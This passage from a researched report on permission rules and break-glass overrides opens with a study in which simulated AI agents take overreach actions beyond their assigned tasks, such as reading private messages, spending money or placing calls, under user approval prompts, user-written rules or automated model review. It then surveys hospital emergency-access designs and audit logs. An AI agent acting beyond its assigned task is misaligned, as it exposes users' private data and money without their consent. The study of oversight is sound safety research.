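The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The preference for "ask" is partly explained by how broad the categories were. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the user had asked for. But both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing else, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance that both actions would be overreach, and without that knowledge "ask" looks like the cautious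 choice.

It is less clear why people with their own rules approved more overreach when prompted. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the 67% leaves out some likely refusals. That can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach actions in this group went through, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because sessions lasted about 11 minutes and this group saw fewer prompts than the per-action approval group. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt that they had already been careful. Yan's data can't settle the question, but they do show that feeling in control doesn't indicate how well people are protected, since participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

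Two features of the design limit the conclusions. The model in the automated-review group referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so the 54% reflects only human refusals and doesn't show what a model would block alone. Yan also counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy to have it. Under per-action approval, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and in real life that approval would have authorised the call. Reading private messages is a more worrying case, with an approval rate of 35% when people judged every action and 74% among those who had set the category to "ask".

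The day was also a simulation. Participants received $10 and risked none of their own money, messages or files. With only one session, the study couldn't test whether they would improve their rules after a bad surprise. Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, which weakened the random assignment. An analysis limited to the 94 people from the original recruitment gave slightly larger differences, of 25.0 and 19.0 points.

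A working product would also depend on Yan's automatic tool labeller. Yan fixed the categories by hand to keep the labeller out of the study, and tested it separately against labels that three people had given to 120 tools. On the 100 tools Yan had not used to refine its instructions, the labeller chose the right main action for 90.0% and exactly the right set of action labels for 69.0%. It labelled data sensitivity correctly for 77.8%, and effects on other people, money or the physical world correctly for 86.9%. On all 120 tools, it got the exact set of action labels right for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for simple keyword matching.

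Sending the labeller's uncertain cases to the user helped only a little. It cut the share of tools that wrongly escaped a "never" rule from 14% to 11%, but raised the share that caused needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The labeller made most of its mistakes with confidence, so those cases were not sent to the user. The human labels, like the model's, were based on the tools' descriptions, so neither would reveal a tool that does more than its description states.

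Yan suggests building narrow rules from repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer a rule that allows them, while still asking about new recipients. This would fit how people seem to decide, one case at a time, and the user would no longer have to approve each message to that colleague. But the system would be learning from the same approvals that allowed most of the overreach, so a user who had approved out of habit could end up with a rule that makes those approvals permanent.

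### Why an approval is not an override

When the shop's engineer approves the new connection limit under "ask", she is following the policy, which leaves that decision to her. Yan makes the same point about the study's participants, whose approvals broke none of their own rules. But Rule 3 denies the write to the customer address table whatever the engineer thinks, so the repair would need an override to go ahead.

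Overrides should also be rarer than approvals. A 97% approval rate can be normal for routine prompts, but if people overrode nearly every denial, the deny rules would be wrong or useless. Reviewers need to be able to distinguish overrides from approvals in the log, because a handful of overrides would be easy to miss among thousands of routine approvals that look the same.

Claude Code currently offers something closer to a settings change than to a break-glass override. The classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Leaving auto mode also removes the classifier's review of later actions until the user switches back, whereas a break-glass override would end with the emergency.

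Fatigue is the strongest reason to keep emergency overrides separate from ordinary approvals on the screen. The testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands were pressing a button they had pressed many times before. If an override used the same button, people would probably press it with as little thought. The hospital screen that makes a nurse re-enter her password and type a reason is deliberately slower, which is acceptable as long as she rarely sees it.

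## How break-glass access works in hospitals

Hospitals accept that slower screen because refusing access outright can be much worse. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department at night, and the doctor needs to know whether he takes a blood thinner. If only the ward that treated him last year can open his record, his privacy is protected, but he may die because the doctor can't check. The hospital could add a rule giving emergency doctors access, but that rule might not help a visiting surgeon who needs the record.

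*Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* (Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues) assumes that nothing should interfere with the delivery of care, and observes that hospital staff often bypass access controls for that reason. Break-glass access officially permits this bypass and records each use.

### Spare accounts and a legal duty

The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from trade associations of medical-equipment makers, describes a form of emergency access with a narrower purpose than most later systems. It is meant for cases where the normal login fails, for instance because a scanner cannot reach the server that checks passwords. The operator may be authorized to use the scanner but unable to prove who she is.

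*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) summarises the white paper's method in four steps. Administrators create emergency accounts in advance, so that they have time to decide what rights and logging each one needs. They make the login details available, for example on a printed page or a smart card, which some organisations keep in a glass cabinet. They monitor the logs for any use of the accounts, and they clean up afterwards. Somebody can lose or steal the card, and a shared account hides who used it, because the log shows only that the emergency account opened a record.

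In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to have procedures "for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of federal regulations, marks this item "Required", whereas encryption of stored data is only "Addressable", which leaves organisations some discretion. The same section requires a unique identity for every user and a way to record and examine activity, so a shared emergency account fits these requirements poorly.

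The rule doesn't mention break-glass, and a hospital could try to comply with sealed envelopes. Certification of record software adds little assurance because it relies on the developer's word rather than a test. According to *Emergency access* (2024) from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, developers have been able to meet the emergency-access criterion since 2017 by attesting that their product conforms.

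### Povey's optimistic access control

Break-glass access for people who can log in but lack permission has a different origin. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of refusing it. In his example, a user with a deadline arrives at work early to find that somebody has changed the printer settings. He doesn't have permission to fix them, and the administrator is away. Nobody would have given him that permission beforehand, because he probably needs it only once.

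Povey sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules explicitly forbid; and questionable ones, which may be justified but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Ordinary access control is pessimistic because it denies by default. Povey's optimistic alternative refuses only dangerous actions. It grants and records questionable ones, and an administrator later decides whether they were reasonable.

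This works only if most users are trustworthy, questionable actions are rare and the administrator can repair the damage. Povey turns the last of these into a formal condition. For every operation T that the system allows optimistically, there must be a compensating operation C such that

C(T(s)) is a valid state, for every valid starting state s.

The system must also write enough information to an append-only log to carry out C later. The repaired state need not be identical to s. For example, if a doctor enters a wrong allergy in a chart, a correction that leaves the mistake visible in the history satisfies the condition.

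Povey suggests that optimism may be worth the risk in health care, where work is collaborative and urgent, but not in accounting, where the danger of fraud outweighs the benefit. He relies on rollback to make optimism safe, but rollback only reverses changes to data, and hospital break-glass mostly lets people read data. Baker (2018), in *Crypto for optimistic transactions*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, points out that there is no "undo" for learning something. Hospitals therefore adopted Povey's optimism without rollback and rely on accountability instead.

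### The Porto system

One of the best-documented hospital designs comes from Hospital S. João in Porto, Portugal, where more than 500 doctors used a shared electronic record every day. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes the rules that the hospital's security commission set. Doctors could read every patient's record, except for more sensitive information such as HIV or cancer results, which only specially appointed doctors could see. Nurses were to have access to patients registered in their own department, and administrative staff had no access.

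The commission also required an override for emergencies and system errors. It works as follows:

1. A doctor logs in and searches for a patient.
2. The system compares the request with the doctor's permissions and department.
3. If the record is restricted, a warning tells the doctor that he is not authorised to see it. He can still open it, but the system will record everything he does.
4. The screen stays frozen until he either declines or agrees and chooses a reason.
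5. If he agrees, he gets access, and the system looks up which superior in his department it has to notify.
6. The system sends the notification automatically and logs it together with his actions.

Ferreira and colleagues call the principle maximum freedom with maximum responsibility. The doctor can always reach the record, but he cannot later claim that he opened it by accident or didn't know it was restricted. The frozen screen makes him decide whether to continue, and the reason he must enter gives his superior something to check against the patient's condition.

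The programming was fairly easy, since the existing access-control model needed only extra data on departments and superiors. Keeping that data correct was harder because hospital staff often change roles and departments, and an alert sent to a former department head doesn't hold anyone accountable. Ferreira and colleagues also asked what would happen if managers received so many notifications that they stopped reading them, but had no answer yet. When they wrote, the notification tools were unfinished and the nurses were not using the system.

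### A third answer beside grant and deny

An override programmed into one record system doesn't work in other systems, such as the laboratory's. Brucker and Petritsch make a similar criticism of the earlier Porto work, which put the override in the application's source code instead of its policy. *How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) moved the override into the decision point. Its model, BTG-RBAC, extends role-based access control with a third answer besides grant and deny: "BTG", for "break the glass".

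Chadwick (2009), in *Break the Glass policies*, a message to the committee responsible for XACML, gives the exact meaning. The user does not have access, but will get it on deciding to break the glass. If q is a request, the decision is

- **grant**, if an ordinary rule permits q, or if the policy lets this user override the refusal and the glass is already broken;
- **BTG**, if the policy lets this user override the refusal and the glass is intact;
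- **deny**, in all other cases.

An application that receives "BTG" (break the glass) only has to show a warning and pass on the user's choice. The policy's author decides which users can receive a BTG response and which obligations it carries. Chadwick's examples of obligations are recording the access, emailing the user's manager and resetting the glass after 30 minutes. The decision point therefore has to remember whether the glass is broken, unlike an ordinary decision point, which judges each request afresh.

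The Porto hospital needed break-glass access for genetic information, which Portuguese law restricts to a limited group of professionals. Those professionals, advised by the ethics committee, asked for the override. Chadwick reports that nearly half the doctors offered the override in the Porto trials declined it, a choice they would not have had if the system had opened the record automatically.

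Chadwick asked the committee to add the new answer to XACML, but the version approved in 2013 kept only the four existing answers. Health care still lacks a common way to express overrides. *Data Access Policies*, a draft guide from the standards body HL7, lists how break-glass is expressed, authorised and declared among the parts that still need work.

### Emergency levels around an existing policy

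BTG-RBAC leaves the decision about an emergency to the individual user. Brucker and Petritsch also provide for emergencies that affect a whole organisation, such as a train crash that fills every ward. Their method adds emergency policies, called levels, to the regular policy. They write p ⊑ p′ when every course of action that policy p allows is also allowed under p′. Each emergency level ℓ must be more permissive than the regular policy:

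p_reg ⊑ ℓ and ℓ ≠ p_reg.

Authorised people switch levels on and off. The system grants a request if the regular policy or any active level allows it, so switching on a level never takes away a permission somebody already had. The system checks the regular policy first and then the levels in order, starting with those closest to the regular policy. A doctor who only needs a small exception therefore gets the obligations attached to that exception, not those of a more drastic level.

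One emergency level might let every doctor read any patient's medication records after confirming a warning. Another, for a major disaster, might drop the confirmation because a doctor treating forty casualties has no time to confirm a warning for each. A new component surrounds the existing decision points and queries them, leaving them unchanged. Hospitals no longer need spare accounts.

In this design, the enforcement point must deny access if it cannot carry out an obligation. This stops people from using the override without a log entry, but a failed log server could also block emergency access during the same outage that made that access necessary. A hospital would need a second place to store the log, such as the local computer.

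### When nobody knows whether there is an emergency

If a policy allows overrides only in emergencies, the system has to determine whether there is one. Ordinary systems treat missing evidence as proof that there is no emergency. In *Rumpole*, Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) object that "no emergency" and "no information about an emergency" are different situations and should get different answers. Their policy language uses the four values mentioned earlier, which come from the work of the logician Nuel Belnap.

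Suppose the facts about a patient come from a bedside monitor and an admissions system. A hospital could write a policy like this:

| Evidence of an emergency | Value | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source confirms it, none denies it | True | Allow the override, with a stated reason |
| At least one source denies it, none confirms it | False | Refuse |
| One source confirms it, the other denies it | Both | Allow it if a second clinician joins the request |
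| Neither source has any information | Unknown | Allow it, with a full written report afterwards |

The responses in the table are only examples, but they use options from *Rumpole*, Marinovic's 2011 thesis behind the language. For gaps and conflicts, the thesis proposes stricter obligations and involving more people. It also lets a policy react when somebody breaks an obligation. For example, if the doctor never submits the report, the system could alert a supervisor or suspend the doctor's right to override.

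Marinovic demonstrated the model by writing a policy for the override provisions in HIPAA's privacy rule, which shows that the language can express realistic rules. In practice, the benefit would depend on whether hospital systems can distinguish a missing reading from a normal one. If a disconnected monitor reports "no alarm", a value that should be "unknown" becomes "false".

### Planned and unplanned exceptions

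If the same exception occurs every week, a hospital should write a rule for it. Ardagna and colleagues build this into their model by dividing policies into four "spaces", which the system checks in order:

1. Authorised accesses (P⁺) cover normal work. If a rule here allows the request, the system grants it.
2. Denied accesses (P⁻) are requests that no emergency could justify. The system refuses them, and nobody can break the glass.
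3. Planned exceptions (Eᴾ) are unusual but foreseeable, such as a doctor treating a colleague's patient. Permissions here can require the requester to fill in a form. Restrictions set conditions that every request they cover must meet, and a request that fails one is refused.
4. Unplanned exceptions (Eᵁ) are everything else. In this version the system always grants them, logs them and alerts a supervisor.

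The system checks P⁺ first, so a rule in P⁻ only limits overrides. Unlike a deny rule in the online shop's policy, it cannot cancel an ordinary permission.

BTG-RBAC works differently for the nurse whose shift has ended when a patient from another ward collapses in front of her. If the policy lets nurses override, the decision point returns "BTG". She sees a warning, confirms and reads the record. Her manager gets an email, and the override expires after 30 minutes.

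Under the sample rules that Ardagna and colleagues give for an invented hospital, an off-duty nurse cannot read the record of another nurse's patient, even in an emergency. Her request matches no rule in P⁺ or P⁻, so the system checks the planned exceptions. One restriction there lets nurses read such records in an emergency only while on duty, so the system refuses the request before it reaches the space where it would have been granted. If she had been on duty and the patient's doctor off duty, she could have read the record after filling in a privacy form, and the system would have notified the doctor without treating the access as break-glass.

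In the same invented hospital, a social worker asks for the record of a four-year-old boy whose doctor suspects abuse. Nobody has written a rule for social workers, so the system treats her request as an unplanned exception and grants it at once. The nurse was refused because the hospital had planned for her case, but too narrowly. A planned exception prevents some misuse of access, but a mistake in one causes the kind of wrongful refusal that break-glass was supposed to prevent.

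The supervisor's review is meant to correct the rules over time. After the social worker's request, the supervisor can add a planned exception for such cases. Ardagna and colleagues give another example, in which a hospital cleaner reads a patient's type of disease to choose the right way to clean surgical equipment. This access also deserves a rule. If the cleaner also reads personal data to sell to an insurer, the supervisor can start dismissal proceedings and add a denial to P⁻.

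Granting every unforeseen request invites abuse. *Access Control for Smarter Healthcare Using Policy Spaces* (Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2010) presents a later version that permits all unplanned exceptions in an emergency and refuses them all otherwise. The system recognises an emergency from recorded facts, such as an earthquake in the area or a patient's heart attack. This removes much of the opportunity for abuse, but if nobody has recorded the heart attack yet, the system will refuse the person trying to treat it. Rumpole's "unknown" would be useful here.

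### Emergency permissions prepared in advance

A hospital can go further by defining emergency permissions in advance, so that staff activate a limited set of rights instead of overriding any refusal they meet. In one of the Belgian cases that Preuveneers and Joosen describe, caregivers hold such dormant permissions, tied to conditions such as time and place, and activate them by declaring an emergency. Alerts and an audit follow, as with break-glass.

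Other designs don't let one person declare an emergency alone. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* describes an emergency team that approves a list of the data needed in emergencies and sets the start and end of each period of access. In *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025), an emergency grant names two physicians and expires automatically, and one of them must confirm it with a justification no later than 24 hours after it expires. Requiring a second physician makes it much harder to open records out of curiosity, but it is impractical for a doctor working alone in a small clinic at night.

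Permissions prepared in advance limit what an abuser can reach, and reviewers can examine them before anyone uses them. They suit needs that a hospital can predict, such as delegation to a substitute when a doctor is on holiday. Ferreira and Lenzini (2016) argue in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation* that delegation should remain separate from break-glass.

But prepared permissions are still rules, so Povey's argument also applies to them. Marinovic and colleagues criticise existing models for either limiting overrides to predefined situations or giving selected people unlimited ones, since both require the policy's author to predict who will need what. It is probably more sensible to prepare permissions for common emergencies and keep a free override, with a stronger warning and closer review, for the rest. People would then use the free override rarely enough for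 somebody to look at every use.

### Patients who refuse in advance

Staff who use break-glass access also override the patient's wishes, or at least act without knowing them. HealtheConnections, a US health information exchange, allows access without the patient's consent only in a medical emergency, and organisations that do not routinely handle emergencies cannot use the function (*Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024).

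When an unconscious patient has neither allowed nor refused access to their records, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. A doctor treating a suspected heart attack would see the patient's medication but not their psychiatric history. This depends on accurately labelled records and a correct guess about the emergency. If the real cause is an overdose, the doctor may need the psychiatric history.

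Preuveneers and Joosen describe a workflow in which the system checks whether a patient has opted out before it lets anyone break the glass. Patients who opt out receive a warning that doctors will not see their records, even in an emergency. The warning makes this an informed choice, and competent adults can also refuse treatment. However, an unconscious patient can't change their mind, and may have opted out to keep a curious neighbour on the hospital staff from reading their records, without having emergencies in mind.

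The choice is also less specific than many patients would like. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* cites research showing that patients want to control which people see which parts of their data. Someone who wants to hide an old abortion or an HIV test may be happy for any doctor to see a penicillin allergy. Letting patients opt out for individual parts of the record would respect both wishes, but somebody would again have to label the data correctly.

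### Deterrence in place of prevention

The most serious objection to break-glass is that it does not prevent misuse. A curious employee can read a neighbour's diagnosis that a locked record would have kept private, and the hospital can only punish them afterwards. Ardagna and colleagues call the practice a "serious system weakness", especially if breaking the glass becomes normal.

Deterrence also has little effect on an employee who is about to leave or who knows that nobody reads the reports. It has no effect on somebody using a stolen login, because the access is logged under the account owner's name.

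Defenders of break-glass reply that strict denial doesn't prevent access either, because staff find another way in. Before the electronic override existed, Ferreira and colleagues saw that a professional who needed a closed file could walk into the medical records room and read whatever was there, and would face punishment only if someone noticed and became suspicious. Staff can get around electronic controls by borrowing a password. A nurse who uses a doctor's login gets all of his access until the password changes, and the log attributes everything she does to him, whereas break-glass would give her access to one record and log it under her own name.

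It is plausible that password sharing falls when a hospital introduces break-glass access, but the evidence is thin, and neither of the following papers establishes it. Bartsch (2014), in *Policy override in practice*, notes that "need-to-know" restrictions often reduce productivity and that users find them a hassle, which gives staff a motive to get around them. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* reports that people frequently share passwords, including with coworkers, and discusses break-glass as a way to improve privacy, but it is about patients and their caregivers, not hospital staff.

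The strength of the objection depends largely on what the override replaces. The AMA points out that many health-care employees are also patients where they work. Requiring a password and a reason adds a barrier to charts that their colleagues might otherwise be able to open through normal access. The objection is much stronger when break-glass lets people who never treat emergencies open records that would otherwise be closed to them. In that case, hospitals can address it by refusing those people the override or by making some requests impossible to override, as P⁻ does.

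The prospect of being questioned deters misuse less as overrides become more common. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that staff in one Norwegian system had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorisation. With that many overrides, an employee can reasonably expect not to be asked about any particular one.

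## What hospital records show about the use of overrides

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff had opened half of the patient records by overriding the system's rules. They concluded that overrides were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also found that the log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too vague, for anyone to check it for misuse.

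### Eight hospitals in Central Norway

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control, describes two kinds of override in Norwegian record systems. Emergency access is for genuine emergencies, and staff should need it very rarely. "Actualisation" is for access that is lawful and normal from the user's point of view but that the rule-writers did not foresee. Both are forms of break-glass access because the user gets in at once by giving a reason.

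Hystad reports figures from Rostad's research on eight hospitals in Central Norway. In one month, staff used actualisation, the everyday override, 54,096 times. That was 17% of all the times anyone opened a record, too many to be explained by a few careless or curious employees. Staff used emergency access 67 times, about once for every 800 uses of actualisation.

Rostad recommended six new preset reasons for actualisation, most of which describe ordinary hospital work, such as handling a referral, answering a patient's question, sending records to another hospital or seeing an outpatient. One is for patients whom staff have not registered correctly, so that the system refuses access to their records even though they are on the ward. The access rule may be sensible in that case, but it depends on registration data that is wrong.

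Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), traces the problem to hospitals' access rules, which usually follow the organisation chart even though patients move between departments as their diagnosis changes. Rostad concludes that access should follow the process of care instead.

### A better rule and 550 overrides a day

Norway has tried something close to this, called "decision-based access", in which the system opens a record because somebody has decided on a treatment. If a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up in a year, that decision gives access to whichever doctor carries out the check-up. Sørlandet hospital trust, in southern Norway, introduced the model in October 2012. Hystad obtained the trust's override logs for August and September 2013, when staff had had most of a year to get used to the model.

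In those two months, staff overrode the rules 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day. They chose from a list of reasons.

| Reason chosen | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
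| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All others | 4,323 | 13% |

Very little of this resembles the case of the unconscious man in the emergency department. Many of the people who used overrides were not clinicians. Secretaries averaged 19.9 overrides each over the two months, compared with 7.6 for senior doctors. The 588 secretaries together made about 11,700 overrides, which is more than a third of the total and roughly twice as many as all the doctors made.

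Staff used a great many overrides even though the trust had given them wider permissions than it had planned. It did so because staff had complained that overriding was cumbersome and the software could not fit the rules to everyone's work. There would probably have been more overrides under the rules the trust first wanted.

Hystad also asked a panel of users what bothered them most. Their top complaint was having too few automatic permissions that matched their work, and their second was having too few fitting reasons on the list, though they agreed only weakly on the order. The second complaint casts some doubt on the table, because people whose true reason isn't on the list have to pick another. They may have chosen "quality assurance" for some of its 10,031 uses because it is vague enough to cover almost anything.

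The Sørlandet case gives reason to doubt that a more expressive policy will by itself make overrides rare. The policy there depended on the patient's treatment, the employee's role and the department, but it still didn't cover a secretary who has to answer a letter from an insurance company. The case doesn't prove that decision-based access failed, because Hystad has no comparable count from before the change.

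### What Norway's Auditor General found

Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) later examined four of the country's largest hospital trusts, in Oslo, Bergen, Trondheim and Northern Norway, and reported the results in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. In April and May 2014, auditors watched staff in four departments of each trust log in, open records and use their overrides.

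Staff again said that the preset reasons fitted their work badly. All the systems also accepted any word or single character as a reason, so an employee could type a full stop and open the record. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the trusts had little basis for checking whether anyone had needed the access.

Many employees did not understand the difference between ordinary access, actualisation and emergency access, and some had override rights they didn't know about. The overrides also opened more than they were meant to. At the Northern Norway trust, when one employee actualised a record, other staff could open it through their ordinary access for 24 hours without giving a reason. Oslo used two record systems, and actualisation in one opened nearly everything, much like emergency access. The Oslo and Trondheim trusts did not use emergency access at all, so an employee with an urgent need had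 to use the same override as a colleague catching up on paperwork, and a reviewer could tell the two apart only by the stated reason.

The hospital trusts rarely reviewed their access logs. Staff in Oslo looked up records more than 100 million times a year. The Northern Norway trust had checked its logs 45 times in three years, and the Trondheim trust estimated that it did about ten checks a year. Bergen checked its emergency-access log every month, which was feasible because it kept that log separate, but it checked other access only sporadically. All four trusts admitted that their methods were unsuited to finding employees who snoop, and Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, considered it close to chance whether a trust would discover one.

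The audit also weakens the argument that break-glass stops people from sharing passwords. Staff in three of the four Oslo departments told the auditors that employees had borrowed each other's logins even though they had an override available. Sharing might still have been more common without the override.

### The Porto logs

The Porto hospital's override was far narrower than the Norwegian ones because it guarded only reports containing genetic information. *From Legislation to Practice*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, explains that the hospital's ethics commission named 11 doctors who could read these reports directly, while everyone else saw the warning. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, covers the logs from November 2007, when the hospital began to label genetic reports, to the end of 2012.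 Until break-glass began in May 2009, the system let people outside the group open the reports without any warning.

The first five rows below are their counts, and the rates follow from them.

| | Before break-glass (18 months) | With break-glass (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports stored | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Accesses by the authorised group | 159 | 567 |
| Attempts by others | 842 | 5,608 |
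| Attempts by others that went ahead | 842 | 3,071 (55%) |
| Attempts by others that stopped at the warning | none | 2,537 (45%) |
| Successful accesses by others, per month | 47 | 70 |
| The same, per stored report over the whole period | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| The same, per 100 stored reports per month | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The monthly number of successful accesses by people outside the group rose by half. The number per stored report also rose, but that comparison is unfair because the second period was more than twice as long. However, the number per stored report per month fell by nearly half.

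The fall is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Doctors probably want recent results more than old ones, so accesses per report will fall as the archive grows, even if nobody changes their behaviour. If the 7,774 reports include the earlier 2,875, as they appear to, the archive gained about 160 reports a month before break-glass and about 111 a month afterwards. On that assumption, successful accesses by others rose from 0.29 to 0.63 per new report.

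### Did the warning put anyone off?

Ferreira and colleagues count the 45% who stopped as people whose access the warning prevented. Chadwick likewise saw the high number of refusals in the Porto trials as a reason for asking people before opening the record. Both interpretations assume that people who stop at the warning don't come back.

The study had no control group, but the authorised doctors are a rough substitute because they never saw the warning. Their accesses rose by 46%, from about 9 a month to 13, while successful accesses by everyone else rose by 49%. Before break-glass, everyone else opened 5.3 reports for each one an authorised doctor opened, and with break-glass the ratio was 5.4. If the warning had kept many people away from the reports, that ratio should have fallen.

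The share of accesses made by people outside the authorised group fell at first. Farinha and colleagues compared the first 15 weeks of break-glass with the same weeks of the previous year. Based on their percentages, accesses by the authorised group roughly doubled, from about 44 to 86, while successful accesses by others rose only from about 186 to 208. People may have taken the warning seriously when it was new and paid less attention after seeing it many times. However, only five authorised doctors opened any reports in those weeks, so one doctor with a busy summer could have produced much of the difference.

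Retries could explain why the ratio hardly moved even though 45% of attempts stopped. Farinha and colleagues suspected that some users would mistake the warning for a program error and try several times in a row. During those first weeks, 130 people outside the group tried to open a report. Of these, 83 went ahead at least once and 98 stopped at least once, so at least 51 did both. Some may have decided case by case, as the designers hoped, but others may have closed the window and clicked again.

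One of the three heaviest users made 259 attempts between 2009 and 2012, completing 131 and withdrawing 128. This nearly even split would result if the user usually closed the first warning and accepted the second. Ferreira and colleagues raise the same possibility for heavy users in general, but they did not match withdrawals with later attempts at the same report. The log records the user, time and report for each attempt, so a researcher could do this without new data.

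The way people stopped is also puzzling. Over the whole period, 2,366 of the 2,537 withdrawals came from users who closed the browser, and only 171 from users who pressed the button for not wanting to see the report. But Farinha and colleagues report that in the first 15 weeks, 156 users' attempts ended with a "no" and 21 with a closed browser. If both papers are right, people pressed the button only about 15 times in the next 40 months. Habits rarely change that completely, so the hospital may have altered the screen or the way it logged answers, or one of the papers may have reversed the two categories. Whatever the reason, a closed browser is poor evidence that somebody considered the patient's privacy and decided against looking.

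Warnings can work under other conditions. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a non-randomised controlled trial among hospital employees who had already opened records without authorisation. Emailing them about it was 95% effective in preventing a repeat, while employees who received no email often did it again. Unlike the Porto pop-up, the email went only to people whose access had already looked wrong, and it told them that somebody had noticed.

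### How reasons become formulas

Everyone who broke the glass in Porto had to choose one of two preset reasons or write their own. Of the 3,071 successful overrides,

- 1,229 (40%) carried the reason that the user urgently needed to see the report;
- 834 (27%) carried the reason that the user belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group;
- 1,008 (33%) carried a reason in the user's own words.

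In about half of the written reasons (525), users said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. In another 57, they repeated that they belonged to the authorised group. With the 834, that makes 1,416 overrides (46% of the total) in which the user was in effect objecting to the rule. Fewer users claimed urgency. A doctor who orders a test to find out why a patient's blood clots too easily has to read the result even though there is no emergency. The rule excluded her because the hospital's list of 11 doctors followed Portuguese law, which reserves genetic information for specialists in genetics.

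The three heaviest users show what happens to reasons after the first few dozen. Together they account for 394 overrides, about one in eight.

| User | Overrides, 2009–2012 | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 137 | "Urgent", 134 times |
| B | 131 | "I belong or should belong to the group", every time |
| C | 126 | Had requested the test (typed), 124 times |

Each user gave the same answer for nearly four years, though the answers may still be true. User C probably had requested all of those tests, and a reviewer could confirm it from the hospital's orders. User B may well have been a specialist whom the commission had left off the list, which a single conversation could have settled in 2009. User A's answer is the least useful because urgency is a matter of degree and the log doesn't record why each report was urgent. The 134 urgent cases from one person suggest that the user either had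 an unusual job or chose that option because it was convenient.

The Norwegian evidence is similar. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where actualisation accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. A third of its most frequent users did not choose their reason deliberately. In the project's interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the procedure irritating, and the others said one gets used to it.

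Employees reasonably get used to overriding a rule that is usually wrong. Someone who has to justify the same harmless task ten times a week learns that the reason they give makes no difference, so they sensibly give whichever answer is quickest. This process, in which an exception becomes a normal step in the work, is often called normalisation. It is dangerous because employees carry the habit over to the rare case in which they should have stopped, and because a snooping employee can give the same answer as everyone else. In Porto, for example, a snooping employee who chose "urgent" would have been one of 1,229 who did so.

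The hospital had only about 16 overrides a week, few enough for someone to read them all. Even so, Ferreira and colleagues had to ask who, if anyone, was following up on the reasons. They also found six blank answers, although the system was supposed to require a reason. In 2012, overrides with a written reason fell by almost 60% compared with the two previous years, and the researchers couldn't explain that either. Doctors may have become more careful, switched to the preset reasons, or found the results on paper.

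### Medicine cabinets and prescribing alerts

Hospitals have two other kinds of override, for drugs instead of records. Both skip a safety check, so a mistake can injure the patient directly.

The first involves automated dispensing cabinets, locked machines on the ward that release drugs to nurses. Normally a pharmacist checks the doctor's order before the cabinet releases the drug. The override lets a nurse remove the drug before that check, which makes sense when a patient is having a seizure and the pharmacy is busy.

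Delay gives nurses a motive to use the override in less urgent cases too. *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey at two specialist centres in Qatar, found that nurses generally accepted the time between an order and the drug's availability. But in 37 written comments, nurses said the process was slow, especially for urgent requests. The hospital system's policy requires urgent drugs to reach the patient within 30 minutes of the prescription. Sixty nurses wanted the cabinets to hold every drug on the hospitals' approved list. These complaints are about the normal process and don't show how often anyone bypassed it.

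Hospitals can improve that route without changing the override. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes a 2016 American project that adjusted stock levels and added commonly needed drugs. Cabinets ran out less often and drugs became available sooner. Faster supply should give nurses fewer reasons to override, although they still have to wait for the pharmacist when a drug is already in the cabinet.

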